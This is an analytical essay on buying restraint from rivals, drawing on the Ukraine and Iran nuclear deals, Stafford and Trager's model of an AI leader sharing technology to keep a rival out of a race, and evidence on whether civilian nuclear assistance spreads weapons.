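Ukraine handed over the tactical warheads before agreeing on a price. When it later asked Russia to pay for the uranium inside them, Russia resisted. Ukraine could keep pushing for payment only because it still held the strategic warheads. In February 1994 Russia agreed to cancel between $400 million and $520 million of Ukraine's energy debts as compensation. Russia left this promise out of the public documents because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same.

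Russia and Ukraine exchanged fuel for strategic warheads in stages. Within ten months, Russia was to send fuel rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads. The Russian ministry responsible couldn't afford to start making the fuel, so the United States advanced it $60 million against a separate uranium contract. Ukrainian experts checked that Russia dismantled the warheads. Brookings reports some complaints and short delays but no serious breach. In May 1996 an argument over the debt nearly stopped the final shipments, but the two governments settled it while Ukraine still had warheads to withhold. The last trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

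The United States had also learned to take smaller steps. Before June 1993, it refused to provide dismantling aid until Ukraine's parliament ratified the relevant treaties. It then offered to start the aid as soon as Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. Around July, Ukraine began removing them from 20 missiles. The change of policy may have helped, though Ukraine was negotiating over many other issues at the time.

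The security assurances, by contrast, had to be kept year after year once the warheads were gone. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American officials made the document politically rather than legally binding because a treaty would have needed the Senate's approval, and they insisted on the word "assurances" over the stronger "guarantees". Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine did receive the benefits delivered while it still held warheads, but Russia broke the promise that had to be kept afterwards.

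Opinions differ about whether Ukraine should have made the deal. On its twentieth anniversary, Pifer called it a win for all three governments in Brookings' *Getting Rid of Nukes*, arguing that Ukraine had secured its main demands, opened the way to normal relations with the West and avoided becoming an outcast. But some officials in the first Bush administration and nationalists in Ukraine's parliament had wanted Ukraine to keep a nuclear force as protection against a resurgent Russia. Later events strengthened their case. Pifer's history notes that in the 1990s few people saw a risk of a major military clash between Ukraine and Russia.

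Ukraine would have had difficulty keeping the weapons, however. Many warheads and missiles would have reached the end of their service lives by the late 1990s, and replacing them would have cost billions of dollars, possibly tens of billions. Russia had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage, and officials on both sides said that launching a missile required orders from both presidents. Ukraine's bargaining position was weak and getting weaker, and it received roughly the commercial value of the uranium. Its experience is good evidence that two suspicious governments can carry out a matched exchange, but it offers little guidance on what a strong rival would demand.

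### The Iran nuclear deal

Under the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. The United States issued its sanctions waivers on 18 October 2015, but they took effect only after inspectors certified that Iran had completed its initial nuclear tasks, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015) explains. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, took out about two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The inspectors certified this on 16 January 2016, and the relief began the same day.

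Iran received a lump sum and continuing income from oil exports. The lump sum was the foreign reserves described earlier, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* puts at nearly $60 billion after subtracting what Iran owed creditors, somewhat above the Treasury's figure. If Iran had been getting only that sum, it could have collected the money in January 2016 and restarted its centrifuges. Instead, international inspectors repeatedly found it within the main limits for more than three years. Two reasons to stay in the deal were the oil income and the threat that sanctions would return.

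The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. The sanctions steeply cut Iran's oil exports, discouraged foreign companies from dealing with Iran, and trapped money it had left abroad, including about $6 billion in South Korea. President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would keep complying if it still received the economic benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. European governments tried but failed to preserve those benefits, and Iran reduced its compliance from mid-2019, according to a later report by the same service.

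Iran could respond in this way because much of what it had given up was recoverable. It had put centrifuges into storage and kept its scientists, and it went on to enrich uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. The other side could also take back the sanctions relief. In September 2025, after France, Germany and Britain accused Iran of serious violations, the agreement's "snapback" procedure restored six earlier UN sanctions resolutions. Each side's ability to punish the other helped sustain the deal while both wanted it, and allowed it to break down in stages once one of them left.

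Critics of the nuclear deal with Iran thought Iran gave too little in return for sanctions relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) summarizes their complaint that the relief gave Iran more resources to extend its influence in the region, and that UN restrictions on arms sales and missiles would expire after five and eight years. On this view, the United States was paying a rival that could simply wait for the restrictions to end. The report notes that Iran did continue to support President Assad's government in Syria and to test missiles, and that President Obama said his administration wasn't counting on a broader change in Iran's behaviour.

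Defenders of the deal reply that it paid for nuclear limits, that Iran largely kept to them, and that the United States was the first to leave. Both accounts fit the events up to 2018. The deal secured nuclear restraint but didn't stop Iran from spending money on other things the United States disliked. Nobody can now test whether Iran would have kept to the limits until they expired, or what it would have done next.

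The order of steps is still in dispute. In June 2026, after more than three months of war, the United States and Iran reached an initial agreement that put relief first. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that it allowed Iran to sell oil freely at once, while calling on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium. But the United States couldn't deliver all the relief alone, because the UN sanctions were back in force and part of the relief depended on a divided Security Council, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026).

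By late October Iran was still refusing to readmit inspectors and wanted guarantees of sanctions relief. It had closed the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil, and was offering to reopen it four days after sanctions ended instead of seven, according to Business Today's *Gulf states plan multipronged peace deal*. Qatar and Pakistan had meanwhile suggested a much smaller exchange, in which Iran would receive about $6 billion and allow unannounced inspections (Weiss 2026, *Qatar, Pakistan propose releasing $6 billion to Iran*). Al Arabiya, citing unnamed sources, put the sum at between $6 billion and $9 billion and said the deal would also cap enrichment at 3.67%, according to Minval Politika's *Ядерный компромисс за миллиарды*.

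Iran has reason to ask where that money would be held. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian funds move from South Korea to Qatar to pay for humanitarian goods, according to testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2023). Within weeks, after Hamas attacked Israel, American and Qatari officials reportedly agreed to keep Iran from using the money.

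## Can shared technology hold a deal together where money cannot?

A deal based on yearly payments of money fails once the leader is far enough ahead to stop paying safely. The leader could instead share enough technology each year to keep its lead constant. The partner's threat would then be as strong next year as it is now, so the leader would still have a reason to share.

Stafford and Trager (2022) turned this idea into a formal model in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs. The paper is a preliminary draft, and searches found no published version. GovAI's public page gives the draft's abstract.

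### The race and the deal

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge, measured in discoveries. The leader starts G discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 unit, and every other amount is a multiple of that cost.

At some point a discovery will produce transformative AI, a breakthrough big enough to change the strategic situation, but neither state knows when. Each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the decisive one, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states, whichever is responsible.

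| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery at the frontier produces transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Cost of an accident to each state (λ) times its chance per period (φ), for each state doing research | 0.25 |
| α | What one discovery pays per period | 0.9 |
| τ | What the winner gains per period after the race | 1 |
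| κ | What the loser loses per period after the race | 4 |
| δ | Value of next period's payoff relative to this period's | 0.95 |

If both states have a discovery, they split its payoff of 0.9 per period, so each gets 0.45. If only the leader has it, the leader gets the full 0.9. The leader therefore has something to lose by sharing even if transformative AI never arrives.

Under the deal, the partner stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the partner one older discovery, which keeps the gap at G. If the leader withholds a discovery or the partner does any research, the deal ends and both states race from then on.

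The deal saves money because the partner no longer pays to rediscover what the leader already knows. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, list avoiding inefficient research spending as one of two reasons for a firm to license its technology to a rival. Stafford and Trager's deal also halves the expected number of accidents in each period, because only the leader experiments and the partner receives only technology the leader has already tested.

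The leader shares discoveries only before the threshold and has no obligations to the partner afterwards. It keeps the discovery that produces transformative AI. With the values in the table, a leader doing research alone takes 25 periods on average to reach the threshold, making ten discoveries and sharing nine. Those nine bring the partner about 4.05 per period, almost exactly what it loses per period once the leader is dominant. The partner breaks even only because, in the model, it keeps profiting from the shared discoveries after that point.

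### Why the gap can't be too small or too large

Using these values, Stafford and Trager calculated what each state would do at different gaps. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the partner breaks the deal, because it has a good enough chance of winning. If the leader is two ahead, both keep the deal. If the leader is three or more ahead, it breaks the deal, because it is no longer worried enough about losing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

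When κ, the loser's cost, is lowered from 4 to 1, the partner accepts the deal at any gap, since losing the race isn't so bad. But the leader refuses to share at any gap, for the same reason.

This is why higher stakes can help. A leader that could lose a race risks giving up τ and paying κ. That loss is 5 per period in the main example but only 2 when κ is 1. Even a partner with a small chance of winning can threaten the leader if the loss would be large enough.

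Solving the model's equations for other values of κ reproduces both of the paper's cases and gives the limits at each gap:

| Gap | Partner's chance of winning a race | Leader keeps sharing if κ is at least | Partner stays out if κ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.1 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 12% | 8.8 | 24.2 |

As the stakes rise, the gap at which the deal holds gets wider. If κ is 10, for example, a leader that is three or four discoveries ahead will share, but a partner only two behind would rather race. No gap works if κ is between 2.1 and 3.0. This is probably because the model counts knowledge in whole discoveries, which Stafford and Trager warn can distort results at small gaps.

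The table also suggests that a one-off gift can make a deal hold. When κ is 4 and the leader is three discoveries ahead, the deal fails if the gap stays at three. But if the leader immediately gives the partner one extra discovery, the gap falls to two and the deal holds from then on. The leader ends up slightly better off than if it had raced. The gift doesn't work for a leader that is four ahead, because giving away two discoveries would leave it worse off than racing. Stafford and Trager consider only deals that keep the original gap, so the analysis of gifts extends their result.

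Higher stakes help only if the two sides reach a deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning. AI could combine high stakes with this feature, so the conditions that make the leader willing to share would also make a failed negotiation more dangerous.

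### When the partner would give up anyway

The payoff from ordinary discoveries, α, also affects whether a deal is possible. Even a partner so far behind that it has no hope of winning has a reason to do research, because its own discoveries are useful. In the main example, a period of research costs it 1.25, including its own accidents, and returns about 3.4 in expected future benefits. It would therefore keep doing research forever, which Stafford and Trager call a perpetual race.

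If α is low enough (below about 0.33 with the other values unchanged), a partner that is far behind gives up, which is called a limited race. In a limited race, the leader doesn't need a deal once it is far enough ahead.

When α is between about 0.33 and 0.5, a distant partner would race without a deal, but the leader is willing to share technology with it at any distance. Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by α/2 per period, because the partner stays one discovery closer than it would in a race. But sharing also avoids the partner's accidents, which would lower the leader's payoff by 0.25 per period. Sharing is therefore worthwhile at any distance as long as α is at most 0.5.

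When α is above 0.5, the accidents alone don't give the leader enough reason to share, so it shares only if it fears losing. The main example, with α at 0.9, is in this range. So if ordinary AI progress is very profitable, a leader will share only if it has a serious competitor.

### What happens when the leader pays money

Stafford and Trager also analyse a version in which the leader pays the partner to stay out of the race and keeps its discoveries to itself. Each discovery widens the leader's lead and makes a race less threatening, so the most it would pay falls over time.

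This causes no trouble at first, because the partner's chance of winning is falling too, and it would accept less. But the gap may eventually grow so wide that the partner would give up racing even without payment. The leader could then stop paying without starting a race, so the deal unravels from its end, as the five-year deal in the previous section did.

Whether the unravelling starts depends on how quickly the leader makes discoveries. Suppose that one more discovery would let the leader stop paying. If the leader has a 5% chance of making one each period, the partner can expect payments for 20 more periods and may be willing to wait. If the chance is 90%, the payments will probably end after one period, and the partner is better off racing now.

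Sharing technology can sustain a deal that money cannot when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. In that case the partner would quickly lose its leverage under a money deal, while a technology deal preserves that leverage and lasts long enough to be worth keeping. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only money works, and others in which either does.

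Money would apparently work better than shared technology in their main example. They don't report a money deal for these values, but the model's payoffs are enough to calculate one. Suppose the leader pays a fixed sum at the end of each period and both states race forever if either breaks the deal. If the leader is two discoveries ahead, any payment between about 3.0 and 3.5 per period holds the deal together. If it is three ahead, technology sharing fails, but any payment between about 2.7 and 3.5 still works.

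Money works here because a partner with α at 0.9 never gives up racing. A race would always leave the leader worse off, partly because the leader would have to share the profits from discoveries the partner made for itself, so the partner keeps some leverage even as that leverage shrinks.

Money is enough to hold the deal together if the partner's leverage lasts, as with the yearly payments in the previous section. Leverage over an AI leader that is becoming dominant probably wouldn't last, and in that case shared technology has the advantage over money.

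The calculation also leaves out the leader's budget. A payment of 3 is three times what a state spends on research in a period, and each new discovery brings the leader only 0.9 per period. The leader would need the income from at least four new discoveries to cover the payment, which would take about ten periods. Until then it would have to pay from wealth it already had.

### Cheating that the other side can't see

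In the basic model, each state sees what the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two ways.

The partner can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. It can't openly use what it finds, because the leader would notice, and an accident would also expose the research. If the research goes well, the partner might reach transformative AI first, and if not, it never falls further behind than it was at the start.

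For some parameter values the partner gains by cheating, and a leader that expects this won't share. But the deal can survive without any monitoring of the partner if transformative AI is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or severe. The partner then saves more by staying out of the race than it could expect to win by cheating.

**Secret discoveries by the leader.** The partner can't see when the leader makes a discovery, so it can't tell whether the leader owes it one. The leader therefore hands over one discovery at each date on a fixed schedule. This can also work if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, have mid-range payoffs, and are each unlikely to be decisive.

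A fixed sharing schedule can't keep the gap constant. With ν at 0.4, the leader makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average. If it shares one every two periods, the gap closes by one step every ten periods. If it shares one every three periods, the gap widens by one step every 15. Alternating between two-period and three-period intervals would match the average rate of discovery, but luck would still typically move the gap by two steps or more over the 25 periods before the threshold. If the leader runs out of discoveries to share, the partner can't tell bad luck from cheating, and the deal collapses.

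Stafford and Trager don't combine the two problems, so their results don't show that a deal could survive if neither side could see what the other was doing. They argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide because it takes people and equipment. They also think a leader could usually hide a discovery only by not profiting from it.

Secrecy looks like a bigger problem in recent models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The gap between internal and public systems could be large in AI, and the leader's companies control when they release their models.

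*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause in which neither country advances. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes can close the same gap faster. In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months.

Once the follower could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. In the example, the pause reaches this point after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes a deal impossible from the start. Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and takes several of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

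Stafford and Trager's model leaves out this effect because it holds the chance of a discovery constant. The effect strengthens the partner's threat to resume racing over time, which gives the leader more reason to keep sharing. But it also makes secret research more attractive to the partner, so a technology deal might need more inspection each year even if the gap never changed.

An international body could both carry out inspections and share the technology, as Stafford and Trager suggest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a body and notes that it could start small, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did when its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

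### Money and technology compared

Stafford and Trager's model treats technology as knowledge that the leader can't take back. They also mention, but don't model, letting the partner use the leader's systems without learning how they work. The table applies the model's logic to that option and to two ways of paying money.

| Form of payment | Can the leader take it back? | Does it keep the partner's leverage alive? | How quickly does it lose value? | What remains after dominance? |
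|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sum of money | Hard, unless the leader's banks hold it | Only if the partner spends it on its own strength | Slowly, depending on what the partner buys | Whatever the leader can't seize or freeze |
| Regular payments | The leader can stop them at any time | No, the gap keeps widening | Each payment keeps its value, but the payments may shrink | Past payments only |
| Shared knowledge | Almost impossible | Yes, if the leader keeps sharing | Quickly, as newer technology replaces it | The knowledge, though it may be obsolete |
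| Use of the leader's systems | Easily | No, the partner learns little | Not while the leader updates them | Nothing, if the leader cuts access |

A leader that shares technology can't later make its partner's engineers forget what they have learned. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption but had largely abandoned the effort by 2000, after the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software (*Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). A partner can therefore be surer of keeping knowledge than of keeping a bank balance in the leader's currency. But the leader loses a way to punish cheating. If the partner takes the technology and races anyway, the leader can only withhold the next instalment.

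Shared technology may be enough to hold a deal together if it comes in small instalments. In the main example, a shared discovery gives the partner 0.45 per period forever, which is worth 9 today. A partner that received one discovery and then broke the deal would lose all the later ones, along with the savings from not doing its own research. A single large transfer of technology has the same weakness as a lump sum of money, and could be worse because it directly helps the partner to race.

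Shared knowledge preserves the partner's leverage only if the partner keeps the ability to use it. Researchers who have done no advanced work for ten years might not be able to resume at full speed, even with the leader's older discoveries. In the model, the partner can stop and restart without any loss. A real partner would probably need to keep its laboratories working on permitted projects and its data centres running. This would worry the leader, because the same laboratories would make secret research easier.

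Giving a partner access to the leader's AI systems has the same problem as regular payments, even though it resembles sharing technology. Access could make the partner's economy richer while leaving the partner further behind in its ability to build AI, so the leader would have less and less reason to keep providing it.

In the model, a discovery yields the same payoff forever, although AI methods go out of date quickly. If a shared discovery lost a tenth of its payoff every period, it would be worth about 3.1 to the partner instead of 9. The partner's own discoveries would lose value at the same rate, so the deal might still be better for it than racing. But a partner with no hope of winning would then earn less from a period of research than it spent, and would eventually give up racing. Rapid obsolescence could therefore let the leader one day stop paying in the main example, where money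 otherwise holds the deal together.

The partner may also learn much of what the leader knows without a deal. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If a partner would have picked up a discovery within five periods anyway, getting it early is worth only about 2.0, so the leader's threat to stop sharing would have little force. The leader would also give up less by sharing, so it might offer more.

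The partner in the main example breaks even because it keeps earning from the nine discoveries after it has lost. If those earnings stopped when transformative AI arrived, the discoveries it expected to receive would be worth about 20 today instead of 35, while its expected loss is about 34. It might still accept the deal as the better of two bad options, because racing would also earn it less, but the deal would no longer fully compensate it. If the partner had instead received money and spent it on houses or hospitals, those would be more likely to keep their value.

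Neither money nor shared technology makes the partner safe once the leader is dominant. In the model, the loser suffers a loss of κ per period whether or not there was a deal, and nobody limits how large κ is. Technology that helped the partner defend itself might reduce κ, but the shared discoveries in the model don't have that effect.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, neither state can do anything after one of them reaches transformative AI. In reality, a partner that saw this coming could sabotage the leader's data centres or start a war, and the leader would want to prevent that. The model avoids this problem by making each discovery equally likely to be the decisive one, so neither state can tell when the race is about to end.

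The assumption may hold while nobody knows what transformative AI requires, as Stafford and Trager argue, but it would become less realistic near the end. With the other values in the main example unchanged, the partner would reject the deal whatever the gap if each discovery had more than about a 37% chance of being decisive. The partner would be giving up its own research for a deal that was likely to end before it received much.

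**Leaks and misuse.** The model assumes that sharing never strengthens a third country or a terrorist group. In the main example with a gap of two, the leader only slightly prefers sharing. It would stop if proliferation harmed it by more than about 0.16 per shared discovery, even though each discovery is worth 9 to the partner. Higher stakes would leave more room for such harm, but the leader would still have to choose carefully which discoveries to share.

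In the model, shared technology is as safe for the partner as it was for the leader. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another GovAI paper on technology races, suggests that the effect of sharing on accident risk depends on the partner. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the partner isn't very capable, the partner won't use a risky technology until it catches up, so helping it catch up could add to the danger. If the two are very hostile and the partner is close behind, the partner cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. On this account, sharing would reduce accidents most when the partner is a close and very hostile rival, which is the kind the leader least wants to help.

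The model includes only two states. Later models also have two sides, including Gan's, Fudenberg and Koh's, and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which treats the race as a series of moves by the United States and China. With a third state, the gap that suits one partner may not suit another. If the deal holds at a gap of two steps, the leader would have to treat a partner one step behind very differently from a partner four steps behind to keep both in the deal. The partner further behind could also buy or steal discoveries from the closer one.

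**The threat to race forever.** The deal depends on the threat that both states will race permanently after a single breach. But after a breach, both would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a leader that expected forgiveness might withhold a discovery now and then. The small penalties that Schelling favours, such as a delay in the next transfer, would deter less, and in the main example the leader gains only slightly more by keeping the deal than by breaking it.

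Shared danger might lead states to slow down even if nobody pays them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as AI capability outruns safety. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and the leader may then pause to let its rival catch up. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The model includes no transfers, but an early one might be most useful at this level of risk, as a way to convince each side that the other meant to slow down.

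*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a gloomier conclusion. In this model, a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which each side deploys its AI, even though the risk gives deployment a negative expected payoff. The remedy is to share enough of the prize that winning no longer matters so much. But the loser receives that share only after the race is won, whereas in Stafford and Trager's model the partner already has the technology when the leader wins.

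## What does the nuclear record say about sharing technology and spreading weapons?

Stafford and Trager's deal has a precedent. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and all members promise to help one another use nuclear energy peacefully. Countries have given nuclear assistance inside and outside the treaty for more than fifty years, so researchers can compare how often countries that did and didn't receive help built a bomb.

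### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had settled by the end of 1966 that no state should pass nuclear weapons technology to a country that lacked it. Their draft would have permanently divided the world into five nuclear powers and countries without nuclear weapons, and it offered the second group nothing in return. Non-aligned countries objected, and so did the superpowers' own allies. Some of the objectors had leverage because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a weapon within ten years.

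The superpowers started revising the draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which must avoid hampering their economic and technological development. Under Article IV, every member has the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, and all members promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Article IV sets no quantity, price or date, so a country that receives little help can complain but would struggle to prove a breach. Schelling found the same defect in the Marshall Plan's rewards for good policy.

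The nuclear powers also promised, in Article VI, to negotiate towards disarmament. This benefit was to come later, and it also had no deadline. The other members had one way to press for it, because the treaty initially ran for only 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators completed one, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. American and Russian arsenals are far smaller than at their Cold War peak, but none of the five powers has given up its weapons.

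### Was nuclear help really the price?

Swango (2014), whose argument Stafford and Trager dispute, denies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty traded civilian technology for restraint. When the United States accepted the treaty in 1968, it had not committed to helping countries that renounced weapons, and it was willing to share technology with some that didn't join. If countries could get the help without joining, it's hard to see how it could have been offered in exchange for joining.

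Stafford and Trager reply that the superpowers could not have won support for the treaty without its provisions on sharing technology. The original talks dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, and those provisions came in when other countries joined the negotiations. Even Swango reports that those countries argued they couldn't join a discriminatory system without getting something in exchange.

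Both accounts can be true, since one describes what American officials meant to give and the other describes what the remaining governments insisted on. For a leader considering an early transfer, the partner's view matters more, because the partner has to accept the offer. Swango's evidence is relevant to a different worry, that a leader may sign such a clause without feeling bound by it.

The connection between nuclear assistance and nonproliferation commitments became tighter after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. According to Gibbons (2020), whom Stafford and Trager quote, most major suppliers then began to help only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements, and the prospect of help persuaded some states to join. This answers Swango's point about outsiders for the later period, but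 not for 1968. The policy depended on most suppliers acting together. An AI leader that offered technology in return for restraint would have a weaker offer if a partner could refuse and buy something similar elsewhere.

The United States has sometimes asked for more in return for the same help. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* discusses American agreements with the United Arab Emirates, completed in 2009, and later with Taiwan, in which the partner gave up making nuclear fuel, the step that brings a state closest to a weapon. Supporters called this the "Gold Standard", but a senior State Department official publicly objected to the term because it implied that other agreements were inferior. Both partners relied on American protection, so their consent is weak evidence of what a rival would accept.

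American officials have also said that restraint makes sharing safe. Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech he gave as an assistant secretary of state, presented peaceful sharing as a benefit that depends on sound rules against proliferation. On that view, a supplier that withholds technology from a country it suspects of seeking weapons is being careful. A recipient that believes it is owed the technology in return for its restraint will regard the same act as a breach of the agreement.

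About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves part of the credit, though they note that many countries are also protected by a nuclear-armed ally. In their view, the treaty negotiations fit their model's result about the gap between leader and follower. The superpowers made concessions because several states were close to a bomb, and most states signed because they weren't too close. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and all three built weapons. That fits the model's prediction that a close follower will refuse the deal, but all three also had hostile neighbors, which could also explain their refusal.

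### Does civilian help spread weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a threat to their security. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. His brief case studies of India and Pakistan support this finding, and he concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

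Fuhrmann's finding about threatened countries is uncomfortable for an AI leader. A partner that expects the leader to become dominant is by definition under threat, so it would have the strongest reason to turn civilian technology to military use. This is an analogy, since Fuhrmann didn't study AI. As Stafford and Trager point out, he also found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Help may therefore raise the risk of a weapons programme while a binding promise lowers it, and a supplier that helps without getting the promise takes on only the added risk.

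Four critics challenged Fuhrmann's article in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010, *Correspondence*), and he replied there. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as help. Kroenig had already published a rival data set in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), which counted only what he calls sensitive assistance: help with designing or building a weapon, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that can make such material by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. He left out research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges, which Fuhrmann includes. Fuhrmann also counts signed agreements, which only permit trade, so some countries may have received little under them.

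Kroenig identified twelve countries that received sensitive nuclear assistance by 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) went on to acquire nuclear weapons in that period, compared with six of the roughly 144 other countries in his data. The other nine recipients (Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea) had not acquired them by 2000, although North Korea tested a device in 2006.

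He then estimated how much sensitive assistance raised a country's chance of acquiring weapons in a given year. The estimates control for income, industrial capacity, military rivalry, having a nuclear-armed ally, democracy and trade. The ranges in the table come from his reported standard errors.

| Comparison | Countries | Recipients' yearly chance, relative to non-recipients | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
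| All countries | 156 | 8 times | 2.3 to 28 times |
| Only countries with a weapons programme | 18 | 4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |

The ranges are wide because only nine countries acquired weapons in 55 years. Kroenig removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time and still found an effect, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them. His treatment of particular cases is less consistent. He cites Egypt as a country that failed to get a bomb because nobody would help it, but his list of recipients includes Egypt, for French help with plutonium in 1980. The list also includes Iraq, for Italian help, though he says Iraq received little assistance. The amount of help evidently mattered, but his variable records only whether a country ever received any.

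Industrial capacity had a much larger effect than assistance. Countries that made steel and had enough electricity were about 31 times as likely to acquire weapons in a given year as similar countries without both. A rival able to compete in AI would already have the equivalent capacity, so the leader's technology might matter less to it than to a weaker partner. Kroenig estimated a single average effect of assistance for all recipients, so his results can't confirm this.

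Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries were more likely to pursue weapons if they received help related to nuclear fuel from the treaty's own agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Earlier researchers had left out the agency's technical cooperation programme, which is the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. Several proposals to share AI under international supervision are modelled on the agency, and this result suggests that passing technology through an international body doesn't by itself make it harmless. The agency's help also has benefits, such as advice on preventing reactor accidents and protecting nuclear fuel from thieves.

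### Why the effect is hard to measure

Countries don't receive nuclear help at random. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries want a bomb, and that 10 of those 20 get foreign help, as do 10 of the other 80. Suppose also that 40% of the countries that want a bomb build one, with or without help, and that no other country does. Then 4 of the 20 countries that got help build a bomb, and so do 4 of the 80 that didn't. Recipients are four times as likely to build one, even though the help made no difference.

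Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), found that countries tend to give civilian nuclear help to their allies and to the enemies of their enemies. The second group would probably want weapons anyway, which makes help look more dangerous than it is. If a supplier instead refuses countries it suspects of wanting a bomb, help looks safer than it is, because the recipients are unusually unlikely to seek one. Countries that often disagree with the United States have tended to receive more aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency after making concessions on nuclear weapons. Such aid resembles an early payment for restraint, and a researcher who simply compared recipients with other countries might credit the aid for the restraint or blame it for the ambitions that prompted the payment.

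Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching recipients to similar non-recipients. In his original data, 76% of the observations for recipients involved a long-running military rivalry, compared with 27% for non-recipients. After matching, the figures were 77% and 74%, and the estimated effect of help grew to more than 13 times. But matching can't account for a government's private wish for a bomb, because researchers can't measure it.

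Comparing only the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes comes closer to addressing the problem, since all of them presumably wanted a bomb to some degree. The estimated effect of assistance is about half as large in this group. That may be an underestimate, because help can also tempt a government to start a programme, which this comparison ignores. The evidence is fairly good that sensitive assistance helps a government that wants a weapon get one sooner. It is weaker on whether reactors and training make a government want one.

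Civilian nuclear programmes can also make a bomb harder to get. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that they add to a country's technical ability, but argues that they also draw attention to any weapons programme beside them and give the country more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011) doubts even the technical benefit. He argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often hamper weapons work in developing countries, partly because it gives their scientists contacts and careers abroad. His main example is Yugoslavia under Tito. An AI leader could hope for similar effects if a partner's economy came to rely on AI systems that the leader kept supplying. This would restrain the partner but also make it more dependent, which a partner worried about dominance wants to avoid.

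### What the Soviet Union gave China and could not take back

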